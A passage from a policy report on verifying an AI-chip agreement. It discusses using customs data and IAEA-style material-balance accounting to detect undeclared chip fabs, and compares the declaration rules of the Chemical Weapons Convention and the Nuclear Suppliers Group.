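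Resist is harder to isolate. OEC's *Photographic Chemicals* puts world trade in 2022 at $6.34 billion for 3707.90 and $258 million for 3707.10. The market for chip resist is about $3.3 billion, and most of it comes from Japan, so most exports must go under the larger code. But the Japan Tariff Association marks 3707.10 as subject to an export-control rule, which suggests that some controlled resist goes under that code too, so analysts should add the two together. Much of the trade evidently has nothing to do with chips, since the United Kingdom, which has few chip plants, was one of the largest net importers of these chemicals in 2022, at $205 million.

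Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 3707909010 (光刻胶)* lists a separate ten-digit Chinese code for photoresist, and HTSHub lists others for helium, neon and xenon. China's public statistics stop at eight digits, so outsiders can't see the trade figures for these codes, but the government could release them without collecting new data. Figures for neon would still miss some laser gas, because ready-mixed gases and pure gases are in different chapters of the HS.

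Changes to customs codes also interrupt trade data series. WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* announces an edition of the Harmonized System with 428 new subheadings and 172 deletions. The main changes concern goods such as vaccines and plastic waste, but analysts will have to check that each chip-related code still covers the same products.

### Following Japanese photoresist to China

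An analyst would start with several years of monthly data and look for changes that growth and seasonal patterns don't explain. Japan exported $863 million of photographic chemicals to China in 2023, or about $72 million a month, according to UN data on Trading Economics. Analysts can also use monthly data to test rumours, such as the claims TrendForce described in December 2025 that Japan had quietly tightened its resist exports to China. A real cut would start to show within weeks, since Japan's Ministry of Finance published *Value of Exports and Imports April 2026* (2026) on 28 May, four weeks after April ended.

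The next step is to compare mirror statistics, the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade. These rarely match even when both are honest. Export values usually leave out international freight and insurance, while import values include them. If these added 3%, Japan's $863 million would appear in Chinese records as $889 million. Dates differ too. Japan Customs counts an export in the month the ship or aircraft leaves and an import in the month of the permit. A gap that remains after correcting for these differences could mean that the goods went to a third country or were recorded under a different code. Mirror statistics are especially useful when a state is cheating, because it could delete imports from its own records but not from Japan's.

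Value per kilogram can help to separate cheap products from expensive ones in the same code. Murashige put Japan's exports to China in this category at 16,000 tonnes a year. If that weight also applies to 2023, the average value was about $54 per kilogram, far below the price of advanced resist. For a mixture of two products:

share of the dearer product by weight = (average price − cheaper price) ÷ (dearer price − cheaper price)

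Suppose resist costs $200 per kilogram and everything else in the category averages $20. Resist then makes up 19% of the weight, or about 3,000 tonnes. If everything else averages $40, the estimate falls to about 1,400 tonnes. These prices are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Changes over time are more reliable. If the category's average price rose from $54 to $60 per kilogram while the price of each grade stayed the same, China would be buying a larger proportion of expensive grades.

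The analyst then compares imports with known fab openings. A new mature-node fab that starts 55,000 wafers a month, with 30 DUV layers and 1 ml of resist per layer, needs about 20 tonnes of resist a year. Imports should rise by roughly that amount as the fab reaches full production, unless it buys from domestic suppliers. Chinese data also show the province where the importer is registered, so a rise in a province with no new fab would be worth a closer look, though the importer may be a trading company that supplies fabs elsewhere.

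The remainder is the part of imports that growth, new fabs and stockpiling can't explain. For a category as broad as photographic chemicals, it will usually be far larger than the reference fab's needs and will often have an explanation unrelated to chips, such as a new toner factory. Inspectors would need the importers' names to investigate further.

### Weighing China's wafer imports

The new Chinese wafer codes allow a more precise calculation. Silverado reports that China imported 839 tonnes of wafers from January to April 2026, or about 210 tonnes a month. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so this is equivalent to 1.6 million wafers a month. That is close to the figure of about 1.5 million implied by the other evidence, if China needs 3 million a month and domestic makers supply about half. The agreement is partly luck, because the imports also include smaller wafers and some products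 for other industries.

Silverado estimates that these were probably China's lowest imports for the start of a year since 2018, although its figures for earlier years are less certain because the old codes were broader. Chinese chip production grew substantially over the same period, so Silverado concludes that domestic wafers were replacing imports. Chinese wafer makers' sales figures support this.

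China exported almost 1,000 tonnes of wafers in the same four months, more than it imported, yet it spent more on imports than it earned from exports. So its imported wafers must have cost at least 19% more per kilogram than its exports. The imports may be better grades, but Chinese makers also charge less for similar wafers, and some of the exports may be solar products. Separating these explanations requires more detail about the goods than their value per kilogram.

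### The surge in Chinese tool imports

Chinese companies greatly increased their purchases of foreign chipmaking tools from 2023. The evidence is clearest for immersion lithography machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 that ASML sold worldwide in 2024, or about 70%. McGuire also puts the Chinese total at about 90, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, though both counts may rely on the same company data. The Netherlands did not widen its export controls until September 2024, and the institute argues that gaps in them gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile.

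Import growth then slowed, but imports remained very high. According to Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025*, China imported $51.1 billion of equipment in 2025, only 4% more than in 2024. By comparison, SEMI (2026) reports that worldwide equipment sales grew 15% to $135.1 billion. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) also found that growth slowed, and that imports were increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, where many of China's main fabs are.

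Customs data were misleading about where China's chipmaking tools came from. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that China's direct imports of these tools from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The three largest American toolmakers still earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, and an industry analyst told Nikkei Asia that they had expanded their factories in Singapore and Malaysia. Someone with only the customs figures might conclude that American toolmakers had lost most of their Chinese business, or that smugglers were sending machines through Southeast Asia.

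Even if every tool from those two countries was American, the customs figures would add up to only $11.1 billion. The missing $8 billion probably includes services, which never pass through customs, and machines from factories in other countries. The figure for direct imports from the US is also uncertain. Silverado puts the US share of China's tool imports at 9%, or about $4.6 billion, more than twice Nikkei Asia's figure. The two sources may use different codes or different rules for determining a machine's country of origin.

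Japanese data agree better with company accounts. Caixin's *Japan’s Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026) reports that Japan's shipments of chipmaking equipment to China fell in 2025. Sales to China by Japan's largest toolmakers also fell in the financial year that ended in March 2026.

Trade data could help identify the type of lithography machine a country imports. According to HTSHub, China has separate customs codes for lithography machines and for two kinds of deposition tool, and records the number of machines as well as their weight. Based on the American Enterprise Institute's figures, an immersion machine costs about $56–78 million, while an EUV machine costs $150–400 million. If a month's imports averaged $200 million per machine, some of them would almost certainly be EUV machines. A state that bought an EUV machine illegally would be very unlikely to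 declare it under the right code, but an honest exporter's records might still include it.

None of these totals would have exposed the fab network that Huawei reportedly directs, because the statistics don't identify buyers. The network's purchases in 2024, estimated at $7.3 billion, equalled about 15% of China's tool imports that year and were probably included in the statistics.

### Gaps in the public record

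Goods sent through a third country can appear in the records as trade with that country, or as two separate trades. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter a free-trade zone. Others count them only when they leave the zone for the domestic market, so a fab inside the zone could receive materials that never appear in import statistics.

Many governments also suppress figures that would reveal a single company's business. They are most likely to do this for inputs with very few suppliers, which are otherwise the best to monitor. For example, if a country has only one maker of a chemical, its government might report that chemical's exports as part of a larger category.

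Delays in publishing trade data matter less for most inputs. A four-week delay is short compared with the three months it takes to process a wafer, but detailed international data can take much longer to appear. Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so a sudden change in the data may disappear a few months later.

Company-level records of individual shipments, sold through commercial databases, fill some of these gaps. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Photographic Chemical Preparations Under HS Code 370790* lists exporter, importer and country of origin among the fields. Many such records come from ships' cargo documents, so they would miss resist that travels by air. They may also name a freight company or trading house instead of the fab.

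| | Public totals | Shipment records | Suppliers' sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's name | No | Usually, but perhaps an intermediary | Yes |
| Exact grade or model | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Sales within one country | No | No | Yes |
| Available without an agreement | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Main weakness | Broad codes | Patchy coverage | Each supplier sees only its own sales |

Suppliers' records are clearly the best of the three for finding a hidden fab, as the House committee's work with sales data from the five big toolmakers showed. Public totals would still help check the suppliers' figures. If Japanese resist makers reported exports worth $500 million and Japan's customs agency recorded $600 million under a code that covered only resist, someone would have left out $100 million of sales.

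### Whether the reference fab would stand out

The table compares the reference fab's needs with Chinese trade. The resist figures are for a version of the fab without EUV that makes 105 DUV exposures per wafer, at assumed prices of $500 a litre for immersion resist and $100 a litre for other resists. The tool figure assumes that the equipment costs $7 billion, the low end of IAPS's range for a new fab, and arrives over two years. Each row assumes that the fab buys everything through the trade shown in that row.

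| Trade | Total | Reference fab | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's wafer imports, early 2026 | 210 tonnes a month | 1.3 tonnes a month | 0.6% |
| Japan's exports to China under 3818, 2025 | $729 million | $12–35 million a year | 2–5% |
| Japan's photographic chemicals to China, by weight | 16,000 tonnes a year | 13 tonnes a year | 0.08% |
| The same chemicals by value, 2023 | $863 million | $4 million a year | 0.5% |
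| China's tool imports, 2025 | $51.1 billion | $3.5 billion a year | 7% |

The total for 3818 comes from Trading Economics. For resist, value is a more sensitive measure than weight because the fab would buy more of the expensive grades than the average importer. Neon would be the hardest to detect, because a year's supply for the standard reference fab weighs only about 160–600 kg and neon shares its six-digit code with helium.

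A share is visible only if it is large compared with the normal variation from month to month. Suppose an analyst compares average imports before and after the plant opens, and treats a rise of two standard errors as significant. If monthly figures vary independently around a steady level, each average needs about this many months of data:

months = 8 × (monthly variation ÷ fab's share)²

If monthly wafer imports vary by 5%, detecting the reference fab's 0.6% share would take more than 500 months, or over 40 years. Real imports also rise and fall with the industry, which would make detection harder.

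The tools make up a much larger share, but tool imports also vary more. Reportify's *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025), a summary of a broker's report, reports that they rose 68% in one month, to $7.1 billion in September 2025. That increase of about $2.9 billion is ten times what the reference fab would spend in an average month. If the typical variation were 20%, the analyst would need nearly six years of data on each side, and the plant would have finished buying its tools long before then.

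By the same formula, a fab is easier to detect in a smaller industry. If a country's only other fab imports 55,000 wafers a month, the reference fab would raise imports by 18%, which could show up in a single month's figures. In a country with no chip industry, the first 1.3 tonnes of wafers would be conspicuous, unless the state imported them through a neighbour that already imports hundreds of tonnes.

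## Material-balance accounting for chip inputs

If every declared fab had to account for what it received, used, shipped and still held, inspectors could look for much smaller discrepancies than customs totals reveal. Nuclear inspectors have used such accounts for decades, and their experience shows what size of loss the accounts can detect and what they miss.

### How nuclear inspectors use accounts

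The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that each state has to run its own accounting system. The agency's inspectors verify the results. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the main terms.

A state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas. An area can be a reactor, a store or part of a plant, as long as inspectors can determine what enters it, what leaves it and what is inside. From time to time, the operator takes a physical inventory by counting or measuring everything in the area. The operator then compares the result with the amount that the records say should be there. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

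MUF = opening stock + receipts − recorded use and shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 10,000 kg, ships 9,900 kg and has 570 kg left. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. Someone may have stolen the uranium, but it may also be stuck in pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Inspectors compare the MUF with its standard error, which they estimate from the accuracy of the measurements. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.3% at plants that make uranium fuel, so 30 kg would be unremarkable. It expects 0.2% at enrichment plants, 1% at plants that reprocess plutonium and 25% at separate waste stores.

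The agency also has to decide how large a loss has to be to matter. A significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium, is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates this time at 7–10 days for plutonium metal and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. One of its goals, according to *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010), is to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within 90 days.

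### A significant quantity of wafers

An agreement on AI chips could define a significant quantity as the wafers behind a chosen number of chips:

significant quantity = number of chips ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

At the reference fab's 63 dies per wafer and 50% yield, making 100,000 chips takes about 3,200 wafers. Cautious negotiators might assume that a cheater could reach an 80% yield, which would lower the figure to about 2,000.

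The number of chips that the accounting should be able to detect depends on what the agreement aims to prevent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Half a wafer yields that many chips, and no national wafer account could be that exact. The draft also bans AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. By its estimate, 16 H100s could do 10²² operations in about a week, so a run at that limit would take about a week on 1,600 H100s, which would need only 51 wafers.

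*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) explains how accurate a balance has to be. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of balances, they should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.65 times its standard error (σ). A true loss of that size would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. A loss must be at least 3.3σ for inspectors to detect it with 95% probability. The standard error must therefore be no more than the significant quantity divided by 3.3. The table applies this to a country whose fabs use 2 million wafers a month.

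| AI chips | Wafers at 50% yield | Largest acceptable standard error | Share of monthly wafer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 51 | 15 wafers | 0.0008% |
| 10,000 | 320 | 96 wafers | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 960 wafers | 0.05% |
| 315,000, a month's output of the reference fab | 10,000 | 3,000 wafers | 0.15% |

Even the last row requires a more accurate balance than the IAEA expects from an enrichment plant. A lower detection target would help only slightly. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) gives the agency's aim as 90% detection with 5% false alarms, a target that would allow standard errors about 12% larger.

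Large nuclear plants have the same problem. Bonner and colleagues describe a plant that processes 100 significant quantities a year with a standard error of 0.5%. By their rule, inspectors would miss the loss of one significant quantity more than a third of the time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* discusses the difficulty at plutonium plants and urges the IAEA to improve its basic accounting.

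Chip inputs have a conversion time too. A blank wafer takes about three months to process, while a finished wafer needs only testing, cutting and packaging, which might take a few weeks. If inspectors closed the balance for blank wafers every month, they would have up to two months to investigate before the first illicit chips were ready. They would need to check stores of finished wafers more often.

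### The odds of catching a steady diversion

Suppose the country's monthly wafer balance has a standard error of 0.5%, or 10,000 wafers. Declared fabs secretly send 10,000 wafers a month to a hidden plant the size of the reference fab. The probability of an alarm in any one month is:

P(alarm) = Φ(loss ÷ σ − 1.65)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below a given value. Here the loss equals one standard error, so the probability is Φ(−0.65), or about 26%. If inspectors reduced the standard error to 3,000 wafers, the probability would rise to about 95%.

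Inspectors could also add up the monthly balances. After a year, the hidden plant would have taken 120,000 wafers. The chance of detecting this total depends on what causes the monthly errors.

| Cause of the monthly error | Standard error after 12 months | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounted stocks | 10,000 wafers | Nearly 100% |
| Unrelated mistakes each month | 35,000 wafers | 97% |
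| Unrelated mistakes and a constant bias, with equal variance | 88,000 wafers | 39% |
| The same bias every month | 120,000 wafers | 26% |

Errors in counting stocks mostly cancel, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If inspectors overlook 7,000 wafers at the end of March, the MUF will be 7,000 too high in March and 7,000 too low in April. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel, and their combined standard error grows with the square root of the number of months. But a constant bias, such as fabs always reporting slightly more scrap than they produce, accumulates as fast as the diversion, so a year of data is no better than a month for detecting it.

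Testing each month separately works less well than adding up the balances. If errors in different months were unrelated, monthly tests would also have about a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm in a year of undeclared production, but they would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year for an honest country.

Annual totals have a drawback of their own, which is that a large sudden theft could go unnoticed for months. Bonner and colleagues describe a compromise called Page's test, which keeps a running score:

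new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + MUF ÷ σ − allowance)

Inspectors raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They can run two versions of the test at once, one with a large allowance and a low threshold to catch sudden losses, and one with a small allowance and a high threshold to catch slow losses.

Bonner and colleagues simulated a plant that lost 0.3 standard errors of material every month for a year. The pair of scores detected the loss 74% of the time when errors in measuring a large stock dominated, but only 10% of the time when the stock was much smaller, so that measurement biases shared across months mattered more. With the smaller stock, even the best possible test, which requires knowing the pattern of losses in advance, detected the loss only 15% of the time. Inspectors would therefore gain more from finding and correcting shared biases than from better statistics.

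Inspectors could keep a separate balance for each fab. Suppose a country has 20 fabs that each use 100,000 wafers a month, and each fab's monthly balance has a standard error of 500 wafers. If the fabs' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the national total is about 2,200 wafers, and inspectors would almost certainly notice a monthly loss of 10,000. But if all 20 fabs estimate their scrap with the same flawed method, their errors could add up to 10,000 wafers.

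Separate balances would take a lot of work. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants in the world that make cutting-edge AI chips, so tracking the chips themselves is fairly practical. But a wafer account would also have to cover the hundreds of ordinary fabs, because any of them could divert wafers.

### Countable items and bulk materials

The IAEA says material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in an area that contains only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Any other result means something has gone wrong, perhaps only a clerical mistake. The same should apply to wafers, masks and tools. A 0.5% error in a wafer balance would come from poor records, such as a failure to count broken wafers or boxes in transit at the end of the month. Inspectors could reduce the error by requiring fabs to keep better records and checking the marks on individual wafers.

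The IAEA warns that a state may hide missing material from a count by borrowing material from another site during the inspection, or by replacing the missing items with dummies. A fab could do the same with wafers, by borrowing boxes from a neighbouring fab or filling the gaps with used test wafers. To detect this, inspectors could count at several fabs on the same day and open a random sample of boxes.

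Bulk materials are harder to account for because nobody can measure how much a fab used. Most resist goes down a drain, process gases turn into other compounds inside the tools, and recycled neon goes through the lasers many times.

American chip plants already have to keep an annual account of their fluorinated greenhouse gases. eCFR's *Calculating GHG emissions* gives the calculation:

gas consumed = opening stock + acquisitions − disbursements − closing stock

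This cannot detect missing gas, because any gas that disappeared would count as consumed. To calculate material unaccounted for (MUF), inspectors would need a separate estimate of how much gas the fab's process had used.

The US rule (eCFR) also leaves room for error in estimating the gas left in returned cylinders, which suppliers call the heel. A fab usually estimates the heel from the point at which it normally changes cylinders. It must check a large cylinder's weight or pressure only if the actual changeover point differs from the normal one by more than 20%. Suppose a fab uses 100 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride a month from 25 kg cylinders and reports a heel of 10%. If it actually left only 8% in each cylinder, it would gain about 2.2 tonnes of unrecorded gas a month without ever having to check a cylinder, enough to supply two plants each a tenth the size of the reference fab. Suppliers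 could detect this by weighing returned cylinders.

The next table shows how much the type of input matters. In this example, a declared fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month secretly supplies a hidden plant. Inspectors check one month's balance with a 5% false-alarm rate. The standard errors are guesses.

| Input | Declared fab's monthly use | Standard error | Chance of noticing the reference fab's supply | Chance for a plant a tenth the size |
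|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 100,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Resist | 7,500 litres | 5% | 64% | 7% |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | 100 tonnes | 10% | 26% | 6% |

For the smaller plant, the resist and gas accounts are almost useless, because an honest fab would set off the alarm nearly as often.

### Checking one input against another

Even a rough account of one input can be useful when inspectors compare it with accounts of other inputs. They can estimate how many wafers a fab processed by dividing the amount of each input it used by the normal amount per wafer. If a fab declares 100,000 wafer starts but its resist use implies 110,000, the cause may be wasteful coating. If its gas use and the running hours of its etch tools also imply 110,000, it probably processed wafers that it did not declare.

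| What the fab does | Resist and gas, compared with declared wafer starts | Tool hours, compared with declared wafer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Processes undeclared wafers | Too high | Too high |
| Sends resist and gas to a hidden plant | Too high | Normal |
| Sends blank wafers to a hidden plant and reports them as scrapped after processing | Too low | Too low |
| Sends blank wafers together with the resist and gas they need | Normal | Too low |

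The last row describes the most careful form of cheating. Suppose the fab diverts 10,000 blank wafers and 750 litres of resist, then claims that it processed the wafers and scrapped them at the end of the line. Its resist account would balance. But processing those wafers would have taken 50,000 etch-chamber hours, a tenth of the fab's monthly total, and those hours would be missing from the chamber counters. To hide the gap, the fab would have to alter the counters or run its tools with nothing useful in them. It would also need 10,000 scrapped wafers to show the inspectors.

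Combining inputs also reduces random error. If inspectors estimate the number of wafers from one input with a standard error of 5%, they have a 64% chance of noticing a 10% excess. Averaging the estimates from four such inputs with unrelated errors reduces the standard error to 2.5% and raises the chance to 99%. In practice, the errors are often related, as they are for purchase flags. Inspectors would also have to update the normal quantities after each process change.

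Some of the evidence that joint checks work better comes from simulations. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) compared ways to spot diversions from simulated shipments. A method that analysed two types of data together did much better than methods that analysed each separately.

The US gas rule includes a simple check of this kind. A fab may use a model based on wafer starts, or on passes through its tools, to work out which processes used its gas. It must then show that the model's figure for the gas it uses most is within 20% of actual consumption over at least 30 days. That margin may be good enough for estimating emissions, but at a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, a 20% gap could conceal enough gas for two reference fabs.

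### What never enters the accounts

A balance covers only material from declared sources. Suppose a state builds a secret wafer plant that supplies 10,000 wafers a month to a secret fab. No declared fab receives or loses any of these wafers, so every declared balance still closes. The same is true of a small secret resist plant. Better measurements and more frequent inventories would not reveal either plant.

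Iraq exploited this gap in nuclear safeguards before the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium at undeclared facilities. The full extent of the programme became known only after the war. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Safeguards that focused on declared sites also missed secret facilities in other countries, although those weapons programmes were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon.

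The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, an effort to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplementary agreement that requires states to provide more information. Inspectors kept using material balances, which mainly test whether a declaration is correct, but they need evidence from outside the accounts to judge whether it is complete.

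Starting the accounts earlier in the supply chain would narrow the gap. Full nuclear accounting begins when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, but states with an Additional Protocol must also provide information about their mines and ore-processing plants. An agreement on chips could start with polysilicon instead of finished wafers. Inspectors might then notice that a declared polysilicon maker had supplied a secret wafer plant. The early part of the account would be less exact, because growing and sawing a crystal wastes silicon that inspectors would have to weigh or estimate. The accounts would still miss polysilicon from a secret source.

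The accounts would still make cheating harder. A hidden fab that can't safely take wafers from declared plants needs a hidden wafer plant or an old stockpile, and either would be another thing for intelligence agencies to find.

### Protecting recipes and yields

Chipmakers would be reluctant to hand over detailed accounts, because competitors could learn a lot from them. Resist use per wafer gives a rough idea of how many layers a chip has, and gas use gives clues to the etching and deposition recipes. Anyone who knew how many wafers a fab started and how many good chips it shipped could calculate its yield, and customers could use that to bargain for lower prices.

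Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy concerns can be overcome, partly because nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But chipmakers may resist disclosure more strongly, because although a fab's location is rarely secret, its recipes are among its owner's most valuable assets.

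Inspectors wouldn't need all of this information to balance a wafer account. They would only have to count the wafers that enter and leave, whether or not the chips on them work. IAEA rules let a state request a special balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. A fab could treat its whole clean room as one such area, with inspectors counting wafers at the doors. But the inspectors would then lose the tool hours and process data they need to compare inputs.

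American regulators faced a similar conflict over gas data. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2012) proposed both changes to the reporting rule for electronics factories and which data to keep confidential.

Alternatively, the detailed records could stay at the fab. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI training, in which inspectors could examine code and data on site but not take data or storage devices away. The fab could also give inspectors a hash of each month's records, as a mask shop could for its files. It then couldn't secretly change the records before inspectors checked a random sample on their next visit.

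In routine reports, a fab could use an index instead of actual quantities. It might set resist use per wafer at 100 for a month when inspectors were present, then report 110 for a later month. Inspectors would see the 10% rise without learning how many litres the fab used. This works only if the fab was not already diverting resist in the first month. If it was, the baseline would include the diverted resist, and the index would stay at 100 as the diversion continued.

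Secure multi-party computation could hide even more. Fabs and suppliers could enter encrypted figures into a joint calculation that shows inspectors only whether the MUF is above the alarm threshold. This would not stop a fab and a supplier in the same state from agreeing to enter false figures, so inspectors would still need to check stocks in person. An alarm would not reveal its cause, so inspectors would have to see some of the underlying records to investigate. Chipmakers would want to agree in advance on who could read them.

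## Declaration rules borrowed from chemical and nuclear controls

Fabs and suppliers will keep accounts for inspectors only if a rule tells them what to report, in what quantities and to whom. Two existing systems set such rules for goods with both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty whose members declare their chemicals and admit inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an arrangement among exporting countries and has no inspectors of its own.

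### The Convention's three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, and the strictest rules apply to those with the fewest peaceful uses. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives an example from each schedule. Ricin, in Schedule 1, has a few uses in medical research. Thiodiglycol, in Schedule 2, can be used to make mustard gas or ink. Phosgene, in Schedule 3, was once used as a weapon and is now a common raw material for plastics.

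The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different thresholds for each schedule of chemicals. It limits each state to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*). The Schedule 2 rules cover sites that produce, process or consume the listed chemicals (same site, *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*). Under Schedule 3, only producers declare their sites, and they give their output as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes (same site, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*).

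| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that must declare | All except laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Producers of more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Sites open to routine inspection | All declared sites | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Exports to non-members | Banned | Banned | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
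| Share of inspectable sites visited in 2024 | 39% | 18% | 3% |

In an end-use certificate, the receiving state names the end user and promises in writing that the chemical has a peaceful use and will not go to anyone else.

The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024. Of these, 4,617 make organic chemicals that are not on any of the schedules. Inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites that year. The visits left no uncertainties about compliance, but after 108 of them inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Before the pandemic they made 241 visits a year, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* says the budget provides for a return to that number in 2027.

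### Why honest declarations disagree

Each state also reports its yearly imports and exports of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, by partner country. The OPCW compares the importer's and exporter's figures and records a discrepancy if they differ by more than the declaration threshold. In the declarations for 2023, 807 transfers were above the threshold, and 567 of them, or 70%, had discrepancies. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives almost the same rate for 2019 (581 of 817).

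OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains the usual causes of discrepancies. Some are clerical, such as an official entering litres as kilograms or writing "1,500" to mean one and a half. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January causes a discrepancy in both years. Goods that pass through third countries or free ports also cause mismatches, as they do in customs statistics.

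National rules also differ. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state counts mixtures with more than 10% of a chemical, while the importing state counts only those with more than 30%, so the first declares 25.8 tonnes and the second 21. In another, the exporting state asks only companies that individually exceed the threshold to report. This leaves out its smaller exporters, so it declares 1.2 tonnes while the importing state declares 2.6. Some states have not passed the necessary laws. In July 2025, according to the OPCW (2025), 118 members had complete national rules for reporting Schedule 2 production.

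If nearly all these discrepancies are innocent, inspectors learn very little from finding one. Suppose that 2% of declared transfers involve cheating and that cheating always causes a discrepancy. Finding a discrepancy would then raise the probability of cheating only from 2% to just under 3%.

Schedule 1 records agree much better. Both states must notify the OPCW of each transfer at least 30 days in advance, and both sides reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. If only one honest transfer in 29 failed to match, a mismatch would raise the probability of cheating from 2% to about 37%. The comparison favors Schedule 1, because 29 is a small number and reporting the same transfer is easier than agreeing on a year's total. But it suggests that an agreement on chip inputs should match records of individual shipments wherever it can. Wafer boxes, mask blanks and tools already carry numbers that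 would make this possible.

### Trigger lists, denial notices and export reports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments, according to its *NSG FAQ*. They agree on guidelines that are not legally binding and apply them through their own export laws. The Group first met in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list covers equipment and materials made especially for nuclear use, such as enrichment plants. A state without nuclear weapons can buy them only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The Group's second list covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools, that could help a weapons programme but also have ordinary uses.

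According to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the Nuclear Suppliers Group created its dual-use list in 1992 to close a gap. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, evidently Iraq, had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build equipment on the trigger list. Assembling etch tools at home from imported parts would exploit the same gap. The Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) say that selling parts should not defeat the controls, but that governments are still looking for a workable definition of a part.

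A government that refuses to license a dual-use export sends the other participating governments a denial notice. They agree not to approve the same sale without consulting that government first, which makes it harder for a buyer to get the item by trying one country after another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also asks for restraint in the most sensitive exports to a state if several governments have issued denial notices against buyers there.

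Since 2004 the Group has also had a catch-all rule, which requires exporters to get a licence for goods on neither list if the goods may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule covers new or overlooked products, but it works only if the exporter or the government suspects what the buyer intends.

The Additional Protocol, the supplementary nuclear safeguards agreement, gives inspectors some of the information that exporters hold. A state that has accepted it must tell the IAEA each quarter about exports of listed equipment, including the quantity, destination and date. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm the details. The protocol's equipment list is based on the trigger list of the mid-1990s, so it leaves out dual-use goods.

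Reports are due within 60 days of the end of the quarter, so the IAEA may learn of an export five months after it happens. That delay is acceptable for a machine that lasts for decades, but in five months a hidden fab could receive EUV resist, use it and finish its first chips.

Under the Convention, a state declares what happens on its own territory, and inspectors can check the declaration. The Group's participants look only at their exports, so they don't learn about sales between companies in the same country.

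### Pakistan's inverters and Iraq's tubes

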